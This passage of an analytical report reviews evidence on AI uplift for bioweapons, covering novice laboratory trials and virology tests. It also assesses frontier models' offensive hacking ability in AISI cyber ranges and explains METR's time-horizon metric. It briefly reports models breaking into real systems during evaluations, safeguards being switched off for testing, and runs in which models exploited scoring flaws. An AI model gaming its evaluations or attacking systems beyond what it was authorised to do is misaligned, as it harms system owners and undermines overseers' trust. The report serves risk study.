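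Sceptics think advice is rarely the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, a suitable laboratory, trained people and an organisation that can sustain a long project in secret. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe the necessary laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed".

A standard example is the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, its own laboratories, and a chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, with graduate training in virology. But its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody, and it turned to a chemical weapon, sarin, for its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to the Soviet Union, which took years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon at a new plant despite having written instructions and experienced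 staff.

The Aum case is especially relevant because the group already had a virologist, Endo, the kind of expert o3 outscored. But one of its failures involved a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, which looks more like an error of knowledge or judgement than a lack of manual skill. Anthrax is also a bacterium, outside a virologist's speciality, whereas a language model can advise on both bacteria and viruses. The Soviet case is better evidence that instructions are not enough, but it concerns industrial-scale production, which a small group might not attempt.

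The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, and the FBI concluded that an army scientist had sent them alone. If so, an attacker doesn't always need an organisation, though this one had professional skill and access to a laboratory. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI for such an attack will probably resemble him more than a complete beginner, because they will already be almost capable of it and need only a little extra help.

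Brent and McKelvey argue in a 2025 RAND paper that experts overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier. They cite the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011 without formal training in explosives, and they argue that people can put the essential steps of laboratory work into words. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn a dangerous technical skill from written sources. It is weaker evidence about virology, where the material is alive and a mistake may stay invisible for days. Brent and McKelvey also did not test whether a beginner could follow the models' instructions.

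The Virology Capabilities Test supports part of their case. Experts wrote questions they believed nobody could answer from the web, and models answered many of them correctly, so some knowledge people called tacit was only scattered or hard to find. But multiple-choice questions cannot measure manual skill. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be exaggerating the importance of this skill, since virologists discussing the risks did not single it out as the main obstacle. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories. But they agreed that only physical trials could resolve the objection.

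A model that answers expert questions well may still be of little use to a beginner, even for writing a plan. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The two models had scored 61% and 60% on the pathogen questions, nearly twice the expert reference. Yet nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero for their plans.

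Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, but the trial was too small to show that. It also had no internet-only group, participants had only five hours, and Beam's refusals may have held some of them back. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, though no one tried to carry out that person's plan in a laboratory. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and the exceptional user may matter more than the typical one for a catastrophic risk.

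## The 2026 laboratory trial with novices and its rival readings

Ho and Berg thought that only physical trials could show whether a beginner can turn good advice into successful lab work. The largest public trial of this kind is by Hong and colleagues. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. AI helped beginners less than many experts had expected. Some readers concluded that a lack of hands-on skill still stops amateurs. Others attributed the result to outdated models, the way participants used them, or Active Site's choice of participants.

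### Participants, tasks and results

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

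Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no method, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

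Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

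None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the p-value was 0.025. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.05 but above 0.0125, the Bonferroni cutoff for the four tasks Hong and colleagues compared this way. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

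Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Like the stages Marcus counted in the GPT-4 study, these steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

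### How much a null result leaves open

Four people with models and five without them finished all three core tasks. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled them. With one more success in the model group and one fewer in the other, the model group would have been ahead.

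The interval is wide because so few people succeeded, which also reduced the trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting an effect of a given size). Earlier laboratory trials had even less power. Gupta and colleagues list one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

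The apparent threefold gain is not statistically significant, because with five people in each group, the results would have to differ by at least four people. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in seven. The gap also narrowed when people who had failed could try again. In the end, laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without.

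Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result was therefore only about one and a half times as likely if models had no effect as if they doubled the odds, and about three and a half times as likely as if they tripled them. So the null result is weak evidence against a doubling and moderately good evidence against a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this trial had.

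Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because otherwise a model has little room to help. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its sequence was so difficult that hardly anyone finished it with or without AI.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in this range. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat on a typical task. This analysis is the best single summary of the trial, but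 the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is less reliable than a planned one. No effect, a gain of 40% and a doubling are all plausible.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would finish with the internet and 27% with models. They greatly overestimated how many would finish, but the ratio between their two predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so they may still have been right about how much models help.

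The few people who finished all three tasks may deserve more attention than the averages. Active Site explains the low completion rates as the product of the chances of finishing each task. That would be right if success at each task were independent of success at the others. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so only the rates for cloning and virus production need multiplying. This gives 2.9% with models and 2.2% without, but 5.2% and 6.6% actually finished. The numbers are small, but a few capable people seem to have done well at everything. Someone worried about a rare, determined attacker would care more about those people than about the typical participant.

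### Novices who beat experts at a computer

Eight days after Active Site's paper, Zhang and colleagues, mainly at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, reported a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices had access to several models at once and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the question sets, switching between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with models or without them.

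The well-known figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices.

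Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the help a model could have given. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding the right source. But the researchers also left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is not very reliable.

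The two February studies do not contradict each other, since a moderate gain at the bench would fit both sets of results.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. That conclusion is fairly reassuring about an amateur working alone. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the result. If physical skill is the main obstacle, newer models should help people plan faster and get further in the next trial, but should not help many more of them finish.

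The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, and it is the task with the best evidence that models helped. The models did worst on cloning, which begins with a design problem that people can solve on a computer.

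Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the transcripts and notebooks of the people who had models. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for cloning had requested the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones, and that only 29 people used a design that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures implied. Many failures that looked like poor technique had started with a bad design, and the models had often given incorrect advice.

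Physical skill still mattered, since 17 people with a workable design failed, but it explains less of the null result than it first seemed to. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. An attacker who lacks skill might also design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for a trial of this approach, which neither February study tested.

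### Outdated models or unskilled users

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect future trials may find more uplift. In November 2026 this was still a prediction based on the transcripts from 2025. Active Site had said that it would repeat its method as models and users changed.

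If outdated models were the problem, the next trial should show the biggest improvement in cloning. If newer models had led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable design, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable design may also have been more careful at the bench.

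Another possibility is that the models could have helped more than they did if the novices had used them better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49.2% on molecular biology, almost twice the score of novices with models. Scale AI concluded that risk depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model's capability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

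If users' skill with the models limited their success, better training should raise success rates even with the same models. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. This seems to count against that explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from heavier use, and people may have asked for the most help when their experiments were going badly. A better test would give much more training to a randomly chosen half of the people with models. The two explanations may become harder to separate as models improve, because models that can handle vague questions require less skill from users.

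### Whether experts benefit first

Some biosecurity writers think that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with training knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model earlier than a beginner. By the time novices start to succeed, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for months or years, and a developer that waits for a positive novice trial will add safeguards too late. The cloning results fit this argument, because a person with some training might have noticed that a design could not work and asked the model again.

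If the argument is right, a trial with graduate students should already show a clear benefit, even while novice trials keep producing null results. The benefit might be mainly time saved, since people who can already do the work have little room to improve their success rate.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the ability, a country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have only 0.2 on average. This calculation assumes that expertise and intent are unrelated, and it leaves out people with a first degree or some laboratory experience. They are much more numerous than people with doctorates and need less help than complete beginners, so they are the most useful group to test next.

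Experts are harder to study than novices because their experience varies so much. One solution is to have each expert do one task with a model and a comparable task without it, in random order, and then compare that expert's two results. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students.

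### Comparing the next trial with this one

Even a trial with an identical design could be hard to compare with the first. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial.

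One difficulty is that the internet baseline keeps changing. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four people in the internet group still admitted to using AI tools occasionally (excluding them did not change the conclusions). Blocking AI makes the comparison cleaner but less like the internet people actually use. If researchers allowed the summaries, the internet group would probably do better and the measured uplift would shrink, even if novices with models had become more capable. Reporting absolute success rates as well as ratios would therefore help. Righetti expects the 2025 results to be useful in this way, since they show how much novices can do without AI.

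Users' skill with AI changes too. One interviewee thought that a complete newcomer to AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of practice. If the next trial shows more uplift, the cause could be better models, more skilled users or both. Models can also change during a study. One team found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewees suggested that developers could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version, and that researchers could measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups.

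One of the practitioners said that people often confuse how well users can apply AI to a task now with how well they will do so over the next few years. A trial measures the first, but anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the second. Active Site's result is a rough estimate of the first, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

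Righetti would run a large trial about every six months and use quicker tests for the models released in between. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million that the 2025 trial cost, because the trial took four people more than a year. He accepts that a dangerous model might be available for a few months before a trial reveals the problem, which may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer cannot tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

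## Claude Mythos Preview and the size of its advance in hacking

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory biology because a model can do the whole job on a computer and testers can repeat an attempt within days. Experts still disagreed sharply about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. Sceptics said that a rival model seemed just as good, that cheaper tools could already find software flaws, and that restricting the model's release was good publicity.

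### Anthropic's claim and Project Glasswing

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, points out that Anthropic announced "a leap" in two skills, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in software that an attacker could use, and exploits use a known vulnerability to make the software do something its owner never authorised. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model could do both on its own, better than all but the most skilled human security researchers.

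Both skills are useful to defenders and attackers. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), Anthropic argued that attackers would probably exploit a broad release. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving the defenders of critical software "a head start".

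Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer restrictions, according to an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

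Limiting access also limited who could check the claim. Most outsiders could not try the model, so they relied heavily on AISI's test.

### The April test as milestone and as deflation

AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated network, where it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks and left open how the model would do against better defended ones.

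In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn used these figures to argue that the model fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied, since it "only managed to get the job done" three times in ten. Other coverage treated the first complete takeover as a milestone. When AISI later tested a newer version, The Decoder reported in its headline that it was the first AI model to clear all of the institute's cyberattack simulations.

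A success rate of three in ten is more impressive if the attacker can try again after failing. An attacker who can try five times, with an independent 30% chance each time, will succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at about 30%. AISI's network had no defenders, so the test could not show which case was closer to reality.

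Quinn also pointed out that Mythos Preview had failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment. Quinn accepted this but still took the failure as a sign that the model lacked some of the skills needed for complex attacks. The newer version then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which greatly weakened Quinn's point. AISI had already warned in April that the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process per attempt.

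Quinn also repeated a point from the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws from fewer than 200 reports that people had checked by hand. Whether those reports were typical of the rest matters more than how many there were, because a random sample of 200 would give the share of genuine flaws to within about seven percentage points. Anthropic's later figure of more than 10,000 came from the partners' own searches, though Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing work around Glasswing, still described the severity of such findings as "estimated".

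### Rival models, curl and the cost of searching

The sceptics' simplest argument was a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The two models looked about equal, and the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe, so some people concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating.

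The security startup AISLE went further, saying that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI, which reports the claim, thought this could be important because many defenders could run cheap models in parallel. But recognising a known flaw can be much easier than finding it, since a tester can show the model the right piece of code, while someone searching for unknown flaws has to go through all of it. A model can also recognise a flaw without writing an exploit for it.

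AISI's figures give some support to AISLE's broader point. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. One of those was Opus 4.6, which had never finished The Last Ones, so matching it on narrow tasks doesn't show that GLM-5.2 can match Mythos Preview on a complete attack.

The evidence least favorable to Anthropic came from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl's code. One was a real, low-severity vulnerability and the other four were false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found issues at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

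Curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The result shows that Mythos Preview added little for a project already checked this thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because even a perfect scanner would find almost nothing if few flaws remained. Most software has had far less scrutiny than curl, so its owners could expect the model to find more flaws.

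XBOW, a company that specialises in simulated attacks, tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and called it "a major advance". It missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW's chart, which The Decoder reproduces, shows how many flaws each model found for every one it missed. Mythos Preview found about 11 and GPT-5.5 about 7.5, which makes Mythos Preview look almost 50% better. Converted to percentages, the same data show that the models found about 92% and 88% of the flaws, which makes the advance look small.

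Mythos Preview's lead was less impressive when cost was considered. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview might cost five times as much as an Opus model. XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A defender with a fixed budget might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, even if Mythos Preview is more capable.

### How Epoch AI reconciled the evidence

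In its June review, Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. The "early" version came from an internal stage of development, and Glasswing partners received the "April" version. AISI's April report covered the early version, not the April version. GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version, so people who called the two models equal were not necessarily wrong.

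Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the April version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten in the same round of testing. Ten attempts per model are too few to settle which is better. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 37% of the time on Fisher's exact test.

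Many of the tests that people first used to compare the two models also had little room left for higher scores, which hid part of the difference. Two newer tests had more room. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in that software, the Linux operating system and other programs. Its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of these allow the kind of exploit that counts as a success, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score and checked that other plausible maximums gave similar results.

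Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index of hacking ability. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning that its score matched the trend's prediction for a model released about seven months later. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

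Epoch AI has good evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend, because the model's whole interval is above zero. The size of its lead is much less certain and could be anywhere from the central estimate for GPT-5.5 to more than a year. The overlap between the two models' intervals does not show that the models are equal. Epoch AI measured both against the same trend line, so if that line is too low, both leads are overestimated, but the gap between the models is affected less.

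The index is also narrow, since most of its tests measure how well models write exploits and only one focuses on defence. Much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own test, on which the company reported that Mythos Preview had exploited every vulnerability. AISI found a similar jump using time horizons at 80% reliability. In February 2026 it had estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

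The other skill, finding vulnerabilities, was harder to measure because every public test of it was saturated. Epoch AI instead counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence for Anthropic's claim.

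But Anthropic had also given the partners up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline. If discoveries grow in proportion to spending, a search budget 3.6 times as large would produce the same rise with no improvement in the models. Discoveries probably grow more slowly than spending because people find the easiest flaws first, but researchers still can't tell from the count alone how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more searching. They could find out by running older and newer models on the same code with the same budget.

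The partners' accounts are encouraging but have the same weakness. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing several models, including some from OpenAI.

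Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence seemed to conflict because AISLE and curl's maintainer were talking about finding vulnerabilities, while the tests that most impressed Epoch AI measured exploiting them. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities were probably fewer false positives and a better sense of which ones were serious. Those advantages can save a lot of work, because a person has to check each report. A working exploit can also save work, because it proves that a vulnerability is real.

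### The summer's break-ins

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender responded in MIT Technology Review with "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype". Its Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), argues that the hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security. It also argues that phrases such as "rogue model" make a product seem powerful while shifting responsibility away from the company that built it.

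The facts largely support them on how the models got in. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of the incidents involved basic methods, such as using exposed login details. These cases are poor evidence that models had become brilliant at writing exploits. They do not count against Epoch AI's conclusion either, because a model that finds an easy way in does not need a difficult one.

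Poor security and dangerous AI can also both explain the risk. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale. Organisations that fixed basic security flaws would be safer, as Gebru and Bender's argument implies, but many have not.

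At first, attacks did not increase as these warnings had suggested. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers were often using cheap open models. This supports the warning that AI would increase attacks, but it also suggests that many attackers did not need a model like Mythos Preview.

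### The hardened network

After the April test, AISI spent five months building a better-defended network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
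| Security controls | Weak | Many standard protections, including automated ones |
| Security team responding | None | None |
| Starting position | Access to the network | Access to the network, plus unintended access to internal systems |
| Successful runs | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 (newer version) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the network, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, is a different task from hacking it.

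Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the network to challenge models for much longer. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC drew a stronger conclusion than AISI had in April.

The result removes two of the April reservations for this network, because models no longer needed a route that the testers had planted and no longer failed most of the time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 70%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 1.4% of the time. AISI says both models also carried out original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. But twelve runs on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks, especially since every run had the same setup error.

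That error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they were effectively attackers who already had a foothold. The error probably made the task easier, but it does not fully explain the result, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

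The biggest remaining reservation is that no person or AI system was investigating alerts or trying to remove the attacker, although automated protections were running. So the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once a security team started looking. A 15-hour attack would give a good security team time to notice something, though many organisations have no such team watching overnight.

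The network differed from most companies' systems in other ways. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy had no cloud services or real users, its software lacked the most recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but a smaller network with no users gives an attacker fewer ways in.

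AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking, so the results show what the models can do without them rather than what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The capability still matters if someone gets around those safeguards, or if open models without effective safeguards catch up.

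AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level.

In September, however, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular still thought attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. AISI and Irregular tested different targets, and a network can follow many good security practices without being "fully hardened". Whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets therefore depends partly on how much protection counts as hardened.

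The December result also does not show that Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview in April, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. But it makes Anthropic's reason for giving defenders a head start look stronger, since models from another company could defeat a much harder network within eight months. AISI plans to test models from other developers. Some runs on the next version of the network will start from outside and others from an existing foothold, which should show how much the accidental access helped.

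## METR's time horizon and whether it measures what it says

AISI borrowed its time horizons for hacking from METR's 2025 paper on software tasks. METR's chart shows horizons doubling at a fairly steady pace since 2019, and people who expect rapid AI progress often cite it. In January 2026 Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the chart's flaws made it "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions". The same month Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, conceded many of the same weaknesses in a note for METR but defended the rate of growth.

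### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step. If so, tasks that take people longer should be harder for models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

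METR gives its paid human baseliners the same instructions and tools as the models. It discards failed attempts and combines the remaining times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

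Each model then attempts each task several times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h, whatever b is. METR fits h and b separately for each model and gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

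Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so the method doesn't force the points to form a straight line.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

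### Reading other success rates off the curve

Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon. In February 2026 METR published a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio is 13.8, so b = ln 4 / ln 13.8, or about 0.53. With that value, the curve gives these horizons:

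| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds |

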